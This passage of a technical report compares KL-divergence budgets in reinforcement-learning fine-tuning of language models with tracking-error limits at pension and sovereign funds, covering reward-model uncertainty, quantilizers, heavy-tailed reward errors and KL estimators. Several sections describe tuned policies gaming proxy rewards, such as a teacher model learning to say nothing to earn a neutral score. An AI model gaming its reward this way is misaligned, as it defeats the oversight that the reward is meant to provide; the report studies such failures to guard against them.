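The theorem requires updates so small that no probability could reach zero. For K equally likely responses, the KL limit must be less than 1/(2K) nats, which is 0.03 nats for 16 responses and half a millionth of a nat for a million. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that no usable budget for whole responses meets this condition.

In simulations with known errors, the formula for risk was accurate to about three decimal places within this range. At 200 times the threshold, it gave a risk of 3.5% for the ordinary limit, when the actual risk was 9.9%. The weighted limit still had a lower average risk, 2.8%, but was riskier than the ordinary limit in one of 20 test problems.

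A language model also can't change the probability of each response separately, because all of them depend on the same parameters. In a simulation with eight responses, the lowest possible risk was 0.8% when the policy could move in any direction. When it could move in only two directions, the risk was 15% with the best limit and 18% with the worst. The directions available to the policy affected the risk more than the shape of the limit did.

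The practical method, Risk-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), replaces the reward with the score S and keeps the usual KL penalty. In theory, S should be divided by the response's reference probability under a KL limit, but the probabilities of whole responses are far too small and uneven for that to work. Among 16 responses to the same prompt, the reference log-probabilities typically spanned 56 nats. RAPO therefore uses S without the division and loses part of the theoretical advantage.

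The researchers measured the loss on 512 prompts with 16 candidate responses each, using a separate reward model as the true reward. When the candidates were equally likely under the reference, the ordinary method had a risk of 29% and RAPO had a risk of 23%, the lowest achievable. When the most likely candidate was 20 times as probable as the least likely, the risks were 32% and 27%. These gains are much smaller than in the three-response illustration, where the variances were chosen to differ.

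The researchers then trained two models with reinforcement learning, using one of 20 reward models as the proxy in each run and the other 19 to estimate the proxy's uncertainty. The table shows how often the last checkpoint within each KL limit was no better than the reference policy.

| KL limit (nats) | Pythia 1.4B, ordinary | Pythia 1.4B, RAPO | Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5 7B, RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
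| 0.5 | 16% | 15% | 28% | 7% |
| 2 | 20% | 19% | 47% | 6% |
| 8 | 38% | 25% | 64% | 5% |

RAPO made little difference for Pythia until the policy had moved far from its reference, but it made a large difference for Qwen at every distance. The exact Qwen figures are somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives the number of cases behind them as about 20 in one place and 60 to 69 in another. With either number, the gap at 8 nats is too wide to be due to chance.

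The reward models in this test were weak. Trained on about 9,200 comparisons, they matched an average of 59% of held-out human choices. RAPO may help less with better reward models. The test also doesn't show how much true reward the policies gained.

Subtracting a tenth of the variance from each score did no better than the ordinary method in these runs. In the simulations with small updates, subtracting the full variance usually made the risk much worse. Subtracting that much is a harsh test of the discount, because the formula μ − σ²/(2β) subtracts almost nothing when β is large and the policy barely moves.

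### What disagreement between reward models measures

All of this depends on the error variances, which Banerjee and colleagues estimate from disagreement between identically trained reward models. Across the ten models in their first study, the median variance of the score for a preferred response ranged from 3.8 on chat prompts to 5.1 on safety prompts. For the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, the median variance was 1.4 on chat prompts and only 0.01 on reasoning prompts.

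If errors on the two responses were independent, the variance of the difference would be about twice that of a single score. The actual variance is far smaller, so most of the disagreement comes from harmless offsets, the constants that each model can add to all its scores for a prompt. RAPO's variance estimates include these offsets. If two responses have error variances of 0.25 and 4 without offsets, and offsets add 4 to each, the estimates become 4.25 and 8, so a 16-fold difference in reliability looks less than twofold. Developers who score several responses to each prompt could remove the offsets by subtracting each model's average for that prompt before computing the variances.

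The ten models also share one underlying network and differ only in their final layer, so they are especially likely to make the same mistakes, and the theorem doesn't allow for shared mistakes. Dividing by the variance makes this problem worse, because a mistake on which all the models agree has a low variance and so receives a high weight.

The weighted limit also works less well when the variances are estimated from a small ensemble. In simulations where the ordinary limit had a risk of 3.4%, the weighted limit had a risk of 0.8% with the true variances, 1.0% with estimates from 20 reward models, 2.3% with estimates from five, and 5.2% with estimates from three, which is worse than ignoring uncertainty altogether. This happens because RAPO divides by the estimated variance, which is sometimes close to zero by chance. If the errors are normal, the average of one over the estimate is 1.12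 times the correct value with 20 models, twice the correct value with five, and infinite with three.

For Qwen, RAPO's risk rose to between 14% and 22% when the researchers used five reward models instead of 20. But the ordinary method's risk also rose, from 28% to 48% at 0.5 nats, even though that method doesn't use the variances. The reward models themselves must therefore have differed between the two tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ensemble size.

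### Shrinking a noisy covariance matrix

Fund managers face the same difficulty with Σ. A covariance matrix for 500 stocks has 125,250 distinct entries, and five years of monthly returns provide only 30,000 numbers from which to estimate them. Ledoit and Wolf (2003), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Sample Covariance Matrix*, recommend replacing the sample matrix S with

δF + (1 − δ)S

The target F keeps each stock's estimated variance but gives every pair of stocks the average correlation across all pairs. F is therefore wrong about individual pairs, but it contains little noise. The weight δ on F minimises the expected squared error of the combined estimate. It is larger when the entries of S are noisier and smaller when there are more data or F is further from the truth.

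Ledoit and Wolf tested this on US stocks from 1983 to 2002, with simulated forecasts and no short selling. With 100 stocks, shrinkage raised the information ratio from 0.59 to 0.91, mainly by cutting the tracking error from 2.9% to 2.1%. With 500 stocks, the information ratio rose from 0.20 to 0.30.

In *Improved Tracking-Error Management for Active and Passive Investing*, De Nard, Ledoit and Wolf used newer versions of the method to track an index of 1,000 stocks with only 800 of them. With short selling allowed, the tracking error from 1983 to 2022 was 0.23% a year with the sample matrix and 0.10% with the best shrinkage methods. Without short selling, the figures were 0.19% and 0.17%, so simply banning short selling removed much of the damage from using the sample matrix.

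*Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios* (Jagannathan and Ma, 2003) explains why a ban on short selling can help even when the ideal portfolio includes short positions. The portfolio with the lowest estimated variance under the ban is the one an unconstrained optimiser would choose from an adjusted covariance matrix. The adjustment lowers the covariances of stocks the optimiser would otherwise sell short, which are often overestimated.

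Suppose two stocks have estimated volatilities of 20% and 40% and an estimated correlation of 0.8. To minimise variance, an unconstrained optimiser puts 133% of the fund in the first stock and −33% in the second. A ban on short selling leaves 100% in the first. By this report's calculation, the optimiser would choose that same portfolio without the ban if the second stock's estimated volatility were about 33% and the correlation about 0.6. If the original estimates are right, the ban raises the portfolio's volatility from 17.9% to 20%. If the volatility estimates are right but the true correlation is 0.5, the ban lowers the portfolio's volatility from 23.1% to 20%.

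Jagannathan and Ma also found that the sample matrix did as well as shrinkage when short selling was banned, but Ledoit and Wolf found large gains from shrinkage under the same ban. One difference is that the managers in Ledoit and Wolf's study followed return forecasts, while Jagannathan and Ma studied portfolios that only minimised risk.

### Applying the same remedies to reward models

Developers need a remedy like this to estimate a full Ω. With 16 responses to a prompt, a policy can change in 15 independent directions, but the scores of five reward models can vary in at most four. The estimated error is therefore zero in at least 11 directions, and a limit based on that estimate would not restrict how far the policy moves in them.

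Banerjee and colleagues avoid this by setting every covariance in Ω to zero. Errors on similar responses are surely correlated, so this constraint is wrong, but it can still help. They also raise the smallest variances to the tenth percentile, so that a variance estimated near zero by chance doesn't dominate an update. A later section covers caps on probability ratios, which constrain the policy directly.

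Shrinkage is a more systematic way to handle the variances. Developers could replace each estimate with δ times the average variance plus (1 − δ) times the estimate. The best δ is the share of the spread in the estimates that comes from sampling noise. If the estimated variances have a standard deviation equal to their mean and the errors are normal, δ should be about two thirds with five reward models and about 0.2 with 20.

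With five models and an average variance of 1, estimates of 0.1 and 4 become 0.7 and 2. The first response's score then gets about three times the weight of the second's, instead of 40 times. This calculation is original to this report, and neither paper by Banerjee and colleagues tests it.

Developers can measure KL precisely, but they would have to estimate how much of a budget weighted by Ω a policy has used. The estimate would tend to be too low because the optimiser favours changes whose estimated uncertainty is small. De Nard and colleagues found this bias in tracking error. When they tracked the index with 800 stocks and short selling, the sample matrix's forecasts averaged 39% of the tracking error that followed, compared with 82% for the best shrinkage methods. The sample matrix underestimated tracking error most for the portfolio it had been used to choose. Developers should therefore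 measure a tuned policy's uncertainty with reward models that were not used to set its limit, and keep an ordinary KL limit as well.

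## What a limit on average distance does not bound

KL divergence is an average over responses, so a policy can stay within its budget while a behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows becomes fairly common. Tracking error has the same weakness, because it can fail to reflect rare losses large enough to erase years of gains.

### How common a rare behaviour can become

Suppose a share p of the reference policy's responses show some behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a poison, and tuning changes that share to q. Someone who knows only whether each response shows the behaviour has less evidence about which policy wrote it than someone who reads the whole response. The data-processing inequality makes this exact:

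q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀)

The left side is the formula used earlier for the least KL needed to remove a fault, applied here to find the highest share of responses in which a behaviour can appear. If the reference policy shows the behaviour once in a million responses, a budget of 0.1 nats allows the tuned policy to show it in up to 1.2% of responses, 1 nat in up to 9.5%, and 10 nats in up to 76%.

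These figures are ceilings, which a policy reaches only by using its whole budget on the one behaviour. To reach the ceiling with a budget of 1 nat, the behaviour would have to outscore all other responses by 11.6 times β. In ordinary tuning with normally distributed rewards, the same budget makes a behaviour that scores three standard deviations above average 26 times as common, raising its rate from one in a million to 26 in a million.

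The ceiling is still useful because it shows how little the budget guarantees. To be sure that a one-in-a-million behaviour stays below one in 10,000 after tuning, developers would need a budget under 0.0004 nats, which is too small for tuning to achieve much. Choosing a reference in which the behaviour is rarer doesn't help much either. If the reference produces it once in a billion responses instead of once in a million, the ceiling at 1 nat only falls from 9.5% to 5.9%.

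A limit on KL averaged over prompts also allows large deviations on some of them. If the reference produces a behaviour one time in a million on a given prompt, always producing it there takes 13.8 nats. A policy with an average budget of 1 nat could do that on 7% of prompts and match the reference on the rest.

### Limits that depend more on the base rate

Other measures of distance give different ceilings. The table compares them, using standard formulas.

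| Limit | Ceiling if the reference does it once in a million | Once in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| KL of 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| KL of 10 nats | 76% | 52% |
| χ² of 20 | 0.45% | 0.014% |
| Probability ratio of 22,026 | 2.2% | 0.0022% |
| Total variation of 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Under a χ² limit, the maximum probability of a rare behaviour shrinks roughly with the square root of its base rate. When rewards are normally distributed, ordinary tuning reaches a χ² of 20 at about 1.5 nats of KL, so limits set at these two values permit the same ordinary tuning. But the KL limit would let a one-in-a-million behaviour reach 14%, while the χ² limit would cap it at about one-thirtieth of that.

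If the probability ratio is capped at M, the tuned policy can make no response more than M times as likely as the reference does, so no behaviour can become more than M times as common. A cap of e¹⁰, or about 22,026, keeps the KL to at most 10 nats, but a KL limit of 10 nats does not cap the ratio. Best-of-16 has a built-in cap of 16, so a behaviour that appears in one in a million of the reference's responses can appear in at most 16 in a million. A trained policy with the same KL, 1.8 nats, could in principle show that behaviour in about 17% of responses.

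Total variation, the counterpart of active share, gives the weakest protection against very rare behaviours, because the ceiling it sets on a behaviour's probability hardly depends on the base rate. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an optimiser under this limit makes an action more likely only if no other action scores higher on the proxy. If the highest-scoring action is harmful, even a perfectly safe reference doesn't prevent the harm.

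Developers could enforce a cap, M, on the probability ratio when the model generates text. They would draw a response from the tuned policy and divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the reference. If the ratio exceeded M, they would keep the response with probability M divided by the ratio, and otherwise replace it with a draw from the reference. The resulting policy makes no response more than M + 1 times as likely as the reference does.

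If rewards are normally distributed, capping the probability ratio between policy and reference at 22,026 would affect only about 3 in 100,000 responses from a policy 2 nats from its reference. It would also lower the maximum probability of a behaviour that is one-in-a-million under the reference from 18% to 2.2%. In practice the cap would affect more responses, because harmless drift in phrasing also raises the ratio on long ones.

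### Quantilizers

The best-known use of a ratio cap is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The motivating example is a system that is told to make money on the stock market and would do so even if it caused a crash. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible actions by proxy reward, then samples from the top fraction (say, 10%) in proportion to their probabilities under the reference.

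An action in the top 10% becomes ten times as likely, and all others become impossible. In general, keeping the top 1/M of actions caps the ratio at M. For any harm c(y) that is never negative, the bound follows in one line:

expected harm = Σ π(y) · c(y) ≤ M · Σ π₀(y) · c(y)

If the reference policy's actions cause an average of one cent of damage each, a quantilizer with M = 100 causes at most a dollar of damage per action on average. This bound holds even if nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful.

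The quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward for a given ratio cap, just as the tilted reference does for a given KL. With normally distributed rewards, picking from the top 10% raises the expected reward by 1.75 standard deviations, at a KL of 2.3 nats. Best-of-10 has the same ratio cap but raises it by 1.54 standard deviations, at a KL of 1.4 nats.

The guarantee depends on the reference already being very safe. If the reference takes a disastrous action one time in a thousand and those actions score highest, a quantilizer with M = 1,000 always picks one. Per-action caps also multiply over a sequence. A system that may make each action ten times as likely can, in six actions, turn a one-in-a-million plan into a certainty, so the cap should apply to the whole task.

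Limits on single holdings serve a similar purpose for funds. NBIM, for example, caps the share of its bond investments that can go to any one low-rated borrower, regardless of the risk its statistical models estimate. These limits protect a fund better than a ratio cap protects a model's users, because a fund that puts 0.5% of its money in one company's bonds can lose no more than that 0.5% on them, while the harm from a single response has no such limit.

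### When extreme scores are mostly error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* asks what happens when very large reward errors are rare but not rare enough. The name comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A score X is heavy-tailed if the chance of very high values falls more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

exp(kx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every k > 0

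The normal distribution is light-tailed. Student's t and the lognormal distribution, both common in models of financial returns, are heavy-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's proxy rewards follow a heavy-tailed distribution Q, then for any target G and any ε > 0 there is another distribution P with

E_P[X] > G and KL(P ‖ Q) < ε

The proof uses a policy that raises the chance of a score above a high threshold h to g/h. Because each of those scores exceeds h, the average rises by roughly g or more. The KL is at most about (g/h) · ln(1/P(X > h)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than h, so the KL shrinks towards zero as h rises.

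The table shows an original example in which the chance of a score above h is 1/h³ and g is 10. The last column gives the largest gain the earlier formula, σt, predicts from the same KL.

| Threshold h | Chance of a higher score, before and after | KL (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Gain predicted by σt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million, 10% | 1.06 | 15 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion, 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.48 |
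| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion, 0.1% | 0.02 | 15 | 0.17 |

If the extreme scores are all error, none of this gain is real. A second theorem implies that when true reward is light-tailed, it can't rise much at a tiny KL, however high the proxy reward goes. Both results also apply to language models, because a response's reward depends only on the finished text.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Reinforcement learning can't reinforce a one-in-a-trillion response that it never samples. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on training, but they expect a bad one under a fixed KL limit when errors are heavy-tailed. They argue, but don't show by experiment, that once the proxy reward is large, a policy gains more from raising the scores of its extreme responses than from maintaining the quality of the rest.

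They did measure the tails of two reward models. For 30,000 random token strings, scores from a model based on Pythia 1.4B looked roughly normal, while Starling's were harder to classify and their upper tail was somewhat heavier than normal. Starling's scores for Llama's texts were roughly normal.

This is reassuring about common responses but is weak evidence about very rare ones. A sample of 16,000 texts, the number Llama generated, has a 98% chance of containing no example of a one-in-a-million behaviour. The researchers also searched directly for high-scoring text and found none extreme enough to produce the effect, though they acknowledge that a stronger search might find some.

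Light tails help most when errors are independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues state that true reward then rises without limit as β falls, provided it has no maximum. This is right for normal errors, because exp(r/β) splits into a factor for the error and a factor for the true reward, so tuning raises true reward as if there were no error. But exponential tails also count as light, and the result can fail for them. In an original counterexample, true reward is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 and the error with a mean of 2. As β falls to 2, the proxy reward grows without limit, while expected true reward never exceeds 2. No best policy exists at a lower β.

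Rare, large errors can make true reward fall as n grows in best-of-n, unlike the equal Gaussian noise that Gui and colleagues later studied. Suppose true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and a glitch gives one response in 10,000 a huge bonus of varying size, regardless of quality. By this report's calculation, best-of-n's true reward rises from 2.5 at n = 100 to 2.9 at n = 1,000, then falls to 1.4 at n = 10,000 and about zero at n = 100,000. Developers who checked the reward model on 1,000 reference responses would have a 90% chance of never seeing the glitch.

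The simplest remedy is to cap the reward. If no score can be more than 5 points above the reference policy's average and β is 0.5, the tilted policy makes no response more than exp(5/0.5), or 22,026, times as likely as the reference does. With capped rewards, a KL penalty therefore limits how much more likely any response can become, at least under the policy that training aims at. Kwa and colleagues warn that capping can distort a reward whose extreme values are real. A trading system with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap, however large.

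### When the reference is only a prediction of people

So far we have treated the reference policy as the standard of safe behaviour. But a language model used as a reference is usually trained to predict what people write, and that training can't establish for certain what they would never write. Suppose people never show some behaviour, but the model gives it a one-in-a-million chance. The model still predicts people very well, since the KL divergence from people to the model is only a millionth of a nat. But a policy 1 nat from the model can show the behaviour 9.5% of the time, and its KL divergence from people is then infinite.

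Cohen and colleagues argue that this problem is worst for simple behaviours in new situations. They study an ideal predictor that assigns some weight to every computable explanation of its data, and more to those that a shorter program can express. One such explanation is that people will act as they always have until some new event occurs, and will then pursue the highest reward. No past data can rule this out, because the event has never happened.

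If describing the event and the new behaviour adds L bits to the program, the predictor gives this explanation at least 2⁻ᴸ of the weight it gives the ordinary one. A policy can therefore follow the new behaviour with a KL divergence of roughly 0.69 nats per bit, or 14 nats for 20 bits. More training data lengthens the description of the simplest new event, but extremely slowly. No real language model works exactly like this predictor, so the theorem is a warning and doesn't supply a number for a budget.

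The researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. A tuned policy played a teacher, and the untuned model served as both the student and the reference policy. The reward measured how positive the student's replies sounded. With a budget of 20 nats for a whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL came from starting the pattern, because after a few silent turns the reference policy was also likely to predict silence.

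With 10 nats, the teacher did this less reliably. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untuned teacher to the 10-nat version 85% of the time and to the 20-nat version 89%. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as high a share of empty turns, which is another reason to budget per response or conversation rather than per token.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 contains such a silent teacher, and infer that the 10-nat policy is more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training data. That inference holds only if the policy behaves this way almost every time. If the policy did so in 70% of conversations and people did so in one in 22,000, the data-processing bound would guarantee only 6.4 nats. Their main point still holds, because people probably behave this way far less often than that.

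They propose a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible predictor gives it and assigns the leftover probability to asking a person for help. As long as the true description of human behaviour is among the plausible predictors, a policy within K nats of this reference is also within K nats of human behaviour. Nobody has a practical way to build this reference. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but the researchers hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might overlook the same thing.

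### Two failures of tracking error

In 2008 Norway's sovereign wealth fund returned 3.37 percentage points less than its benchmark, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's annual report for that year, *Government Pension Fund*. The fund's limit on expected tracking error was 1.5 points, and it started the year at 0.43. If returns were normally distributed, a fund that used its whole limit would fall this far short about one year in 80. At a tracking error of 0.43, the shortfall was nearly eight standard deviations.

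Most of the loss came from bonds. The managers had spread the money over separate mandates, but many of these relied on the same two assumptions, that borrowers would repay and that the bonds would stay easy to sell. When both assumptions failed, positions that had looked independent lost money together. Expected tracking error passed the limit at the end of October, although the fund's positions had changed little, mainly because markets had become more volatile and more correlated.

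The Norwegian Government's *Main aspects of the management of the Government Pension Fund* adds that the strategies behind the loss had used little of the tracking-error limit, because the measure doesn't adequately capture very rare events. It compares these strategies to selling insurance against a crisis. To see why such a position looks safe, suppose it gains 0.1 points in 49 years out of 50 and loses 5 points in the other. A manager looking at ten years of returns has an 82% chance of seeing no loss, and would then estimate a tracking error of zero.

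A year earlier, funds that traded shares by computer model had suffered sudden losses while the wider market was fairly calm. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, cite press reports that some of the most consistently profitable of these funds lost 5% to 30% that month. They simulated a simple strategy that buys the previous day's losers and sells its winners. It lost 6.85% between 7 and 9 August, or 7.6 standard deviations based on its 2006 record, and then gained 5.92% on 10 August. Many funds had cut their positions by then and missed part of the rebound.

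Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, which moved prices against every fund with similar holdings and forced some of them to sell too. They call this explanation tentative because they had no access to the funds' records. Their follow-up study, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (2011), used transaction data and found signs that the trouble began in July. It also suggests that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew starting on 8 August. Each fund's tracking error, estimated from its past returns, did not show what would happen if the others sold.

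Losses from sharing positions with others don't carry over to language models, but the failure of forecasts in 2008 has a closer parallel. Developers measure KL and how often a behaviour occurs on a fixed set of prompts. If users find and share a prompt that triggers a rare behaviour, that behaviour can quickly become common without any change to the model, much as the Norwegian fund exceeded its limit without taking larger positions.

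### Expected shortfall

After 2008, the Norwegian fund's managers added checks that depend less on statistical models, including how concentrated the holdings are and how quickly they could sell them. They now also calculate expected shortfall, which NBIM defines as the average loss in the worst q percent of cases.

Two funds with the same tracking error can have very different expected shortfalls. In a hypothetical example, funds A and B both have the same average return as their benchmark and a tracking error of 1% a year. Fund A's relative returns are normally distributed. Fund B beats the benchmark by 0.1 percentage points in 99 years out of 100 and trails it by 9.95 points in the other.

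| | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 1% | 1% |
| Relative return at the 2nd percentile | −2.05 points | +0.10 points |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% of years | 2.67 points | 9.95 points |

The second row is the basis of value at risk. It makes Fund B look safer because it shows where the worst 2% of years begin but does not measure how bad they get. Expected shortfall averages the losses beyond such a threshold. Funds still need tracking error for ordinary years, since expected shortfall depends on a few extreme cases and is hard to estimate. If the data used to estimate it contain no crisis, expected shortfall can be as misleading as tracking error was in 2008.

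If a ratio cap prevents a tuned language model from making any response more than 1,000 times as likely as the reference policy does, the highest average harm the model can cause equals the reference policy's expected shortfall, which is the average harm in the worst 0.1% of its responses. Developers who can score harm reliably can therefore estimate the worst case under a cap of M before they tune anything, by sampling the reference policy and averaging the harm in the worst 1/M of its responses. With a cap of 1,000, a sample of 10,000 responses leaves only ten to average. With a cap of 22,026, it takes about 220,000 responses to leave ten.

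## Monitoring the budget and justifying the number

A limit does little good unless someone monitors it and can justify its size. Two large public funds publish enough to show how they do both. Language model developers publish much less, and they must also decide how to measure KL before they can monitor a limit on it.

### Norway's limit and the room beneath it

Norway's finance ministry allows its sovereign wealth fund an expected tracking error of up to 125 basis points (1.25 percentage points). In a letter to the ministry in late 2025, Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, reported an expected tracking error of 41 basis points, close to the five-year average of 43. The bank calculates this forecast by applying three years of price data to the fund's holdings. It then compares the forecast with the tracking error calculated from actual returns, and reports that the two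 agreed well over the past five years.

That comparison can be quite precise. If weekly returns are independent and normally distributed, a tracking error estimated from five years of them has a standard error of about 4% of its value. Skill is much harder to estimate from the same data. The fund beat its benchmark by 0.30 percentage points a year over that period, which is only about 1.6 standard errors above zero at a tracking error of 0.43 points.

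The tracking-error forecast can change even when nobody trades. It was 9 basis points lower than at the previous review, in 2021, mainly because the market turmoil of the pandemic had dropped out of the three-year window. When markets turn volatile, the forecast rises even if the bank keeps its positions, as happened in 2008. A fund close to its limit might then have to cut those positions just when their expected returns were highest. The bank therefore stays well below the limit, which also leaves room for new opportunities. With the forecast at 41 basis points, market volatility could triple before an unchanged portfolio reached the limit of 125.

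This reasoning explains why the bank wants slack, but not why the limit is 125 basis points. The bank judges the limit sufficient for the way it now manages the fund, but says more volatile markets could justify a higher one. The bank's board has also set a limit of 375 basis points on expected shortfall, calculated over the worst 2.5% of cases, and the measured figure was 111. The calculation keeps all the data since 2007, so it always includes the 2008 crisis.

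Tracking error works less well for the fund's unlisted property and renewable energy projects. They are not in the benchmark and have no continuous market price, so Norges Bank has to model their weekly returns. Its letter *Regulation of unlisted investments in the management mandate* (2023) puts the expected tracking error at 36 basis points for the whole fund and 23 for its listed investments alone. The letter also estimates the effect of adding private equity (shares in unlisted companies).

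| Share of fund in private equity | Expected tracking error | Highest since 2012, in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 46 |
| 3% | 76 | 123 |
| 5% | 120 | 194 |

A 5% holding would fit within the limit under the conditions of mid-2023 but would far exceed it in the worst conditions since 2012. The bank couldn't sell such holdings quickly to get back under the limit, so it sets separate limits for unlisted investments, for example on regions and business partners. For the simulation, it used an outside supplier's model, partly because other people can verify it, although that model shows higher volatility than the bank's own.

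### CalPERS converts many limits into one

The board of CalPERS used to set a target and a permitted range for each asset class. In November 2025 its staff proposed a reference portfolio of 75% shares and 25% bonds, with a single limit on tracking error, which CalPERS calls active risk. According to CalPERS's *Asset Liability Management* (2025), the staff converted the existing ranges and other discretion into a single tracking-error figure of about 450 basis points. The portfolio was using about 230 at the time. The staff expected to operate between 250 and 350 and recommended a limit of 400, which they called reasonable given "where the portfolio is today and our long run risk tolerance".

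The figures of 450 and 230 were calculated with a risk model, and the operating range and the limit are judgements that start from them. For a $500 billion fund, the staff's example, a tracking error of 400 basis points means that the fund's result differs from the reference portfolio's by more than $20 billion in about one year out of three.

After the board adopted the reference portfolio and the limit, Deming (2026), in *Total Fund Policy Review*, presented the resulting policy changes, including a larger role for outside consultants in overseeing the risk model. The text put to the committee, CalPERS's *Public Employees’ Retirement Fund Investment Policy* (2026), warns that calculated active risk may differ from the realised figure because models contain errors and valuations of private assets arrive late. If active risk exceeds 400, staff must notify the committee, explain the cause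 and discuss possible responses, but they don't have to sell assets. They should consider trading costs and whether the excess will probably reverse without action.

Both funds' documents let an outsider compare the tracking-error limit with how much of it the fund is using, and see who made each decision. They don't derive the limit from the textbook rule that the best tracking error is the information ratio divided by risk aversion. Both inputs are hard to estimate, and doubling the assumed information ratio would double the resulting tracking error.

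### A controller that aims for a KL target

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the formula for the controller, mentioned earlier, that adjusted β to keep some of their runs near a target KL:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Suppose the target is 8 nats, β is 0.10 and the policy has reached 10 nats. The policy is 25% above the target, but the formula caps the relative error e at 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.102. If the policy had reached only 7 nats, e would be −0.125 and β would fall to 0.0988. At the fastest permitted rate, β takes 35 updates to double. The paper's training runs were long enough for roughly 2,000 to 4,000 updates.

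One experiment used a KL target of 8 nats for responses of only 24 tokens, which allowed an average of a third of a nat per token. In the style experiments, the KL term also kept the text coherent and on topic, which the people comparing responses did not have to judge.

Lambert doesn't explain why most later developers returned to a fixed β, or why TRL, a popular training library, deleted its version of the controller. One likely reason is that a fixed β is simpler, since it leaves the training objective unchanged throughout a run. The controller also lowers β whenever the policy's KL is below the target, even if the reward model is too poor to justify moving further from the reference.

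A one-sided controller would avoid this. It would raise β when KL exceeded the limit and later let β fall back, but never below the value the developers chose based on the proxy's reliability and the harm from straying from the reference. This suggestion is original and still needs testing.

*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used an adaptive β with starting values from 0.2 to 0.4 and discarded every run that ended with a KL above 20. The reason given for this limit is that larger KL values went with repetitive text that exploited the reward, though this comes from experience with one kind of task.

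The method in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) chooses β separately for each training example. It uses the current model and the reference to estimate how the policy would behave under a slightly different β. A single published coefficient can't describe such a run, so the measured KL is more important.

### Estimating KL from samples

Developers estimate KL by averaging a function of the log-ratio, L = ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), over a sample of the tuned policy's responses. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) compares three such functions, called K1, K2 and K3. The table shows the value of each for a response whose probability has doubled and for one whose probability has halved.

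| Estimator | Formula | Doubled | Halved | Biased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | L | 0.69 | −0.69 | No |
| K2 | L²/2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | Yes |
| K3 | L + exp(−L) − 1 | 0.19 | 0.31 | No |

K1 follows from the definition of KL, but its values can be positive or negative, so a small sample gives a noisy average. K3 adds a term that averages to zero over the tuned policy's responses and often cancels part of the noise. In Tang and Munos's simulations, K3 had the lowest error overall. K2 had lower error than K1 in small samples, but its bias kept that error from shrinking as the sample grew.

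The advantage of K3 depends on how far the policy has moved from its reference. The next table shows an original calculation for normally distributed rewards, with each estimator applied to the whole response at once.

| True KL (nats) | Standard deviation of K1 | Standard deviation of K3 | Average of K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

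At a KL divergence of 2 nats, a sample of 400 responses gives K1 a standard error of 0.10 and K3 one of 0.35. Developers usually apply K3 to each token and add the results, which greatly reduces the error. If the 2 nats are spread evenly over 200 tokens with normally distributed log-ratios, the standard deviation of K3 falls to 0.2 per response. But one unusual token can still distort the average. If the reference gives a token a probability of 50% and the tuned policy gives it 0.1%, K3 is 493 the rare times the policy produces it.

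*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested the estimators on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens together instead of writing them one after another. Rare, extreme spikes of this kind ruined training with K3, while training with K2 remained stable. K1 on a large sample is the safest choice for reporting a budget, because it is unbiased at any distance from the reference and its standard error is easy to calculate.

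### A sound measurement can make a faulty penalty

Training software needs the gradient of KL, which measures how KL changes when the model's parameters change slightly. A small parameter change alters both the log-ratio of each response and how often the model produces that response. Software that simply differentiates an estimate of KL captures only the first effect.

Tang and Munos show that the gradient of K1 averages to zero, so a penalty built by differentiating it adds noise without holding the policy back. Differentiating K3 penalises the KL taken in the other direction, which is averaged over the reference policy's responses. K2 is a biased measurement of KL, but its gradient is correct when the software treats the response as a single unit. If the software works token by token, even K2's gradient misses the effect of each token on the ones that follow.

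In the bread example with β = 1, reversing the direction of KL raises the probability of the wrong answer, C, from 53% to 57% and lowers the expected true reward from 0.29 to 0.22 (original calculation). The policy's KL hardly changes, from 0.32 to 0.34 nats, so a developer who watched only KL wouldn't notice the reversal.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the effect by training language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. They either subtracted the estimate from the reward or added it to the loss, the quantity that the software differentiates.

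| | Estimate in the reward | Estimate in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient, stable training | Gradient averages zero, unstable training |
| K3 | Wrong gradient, training collapsed | Wrong gradient, stable training |

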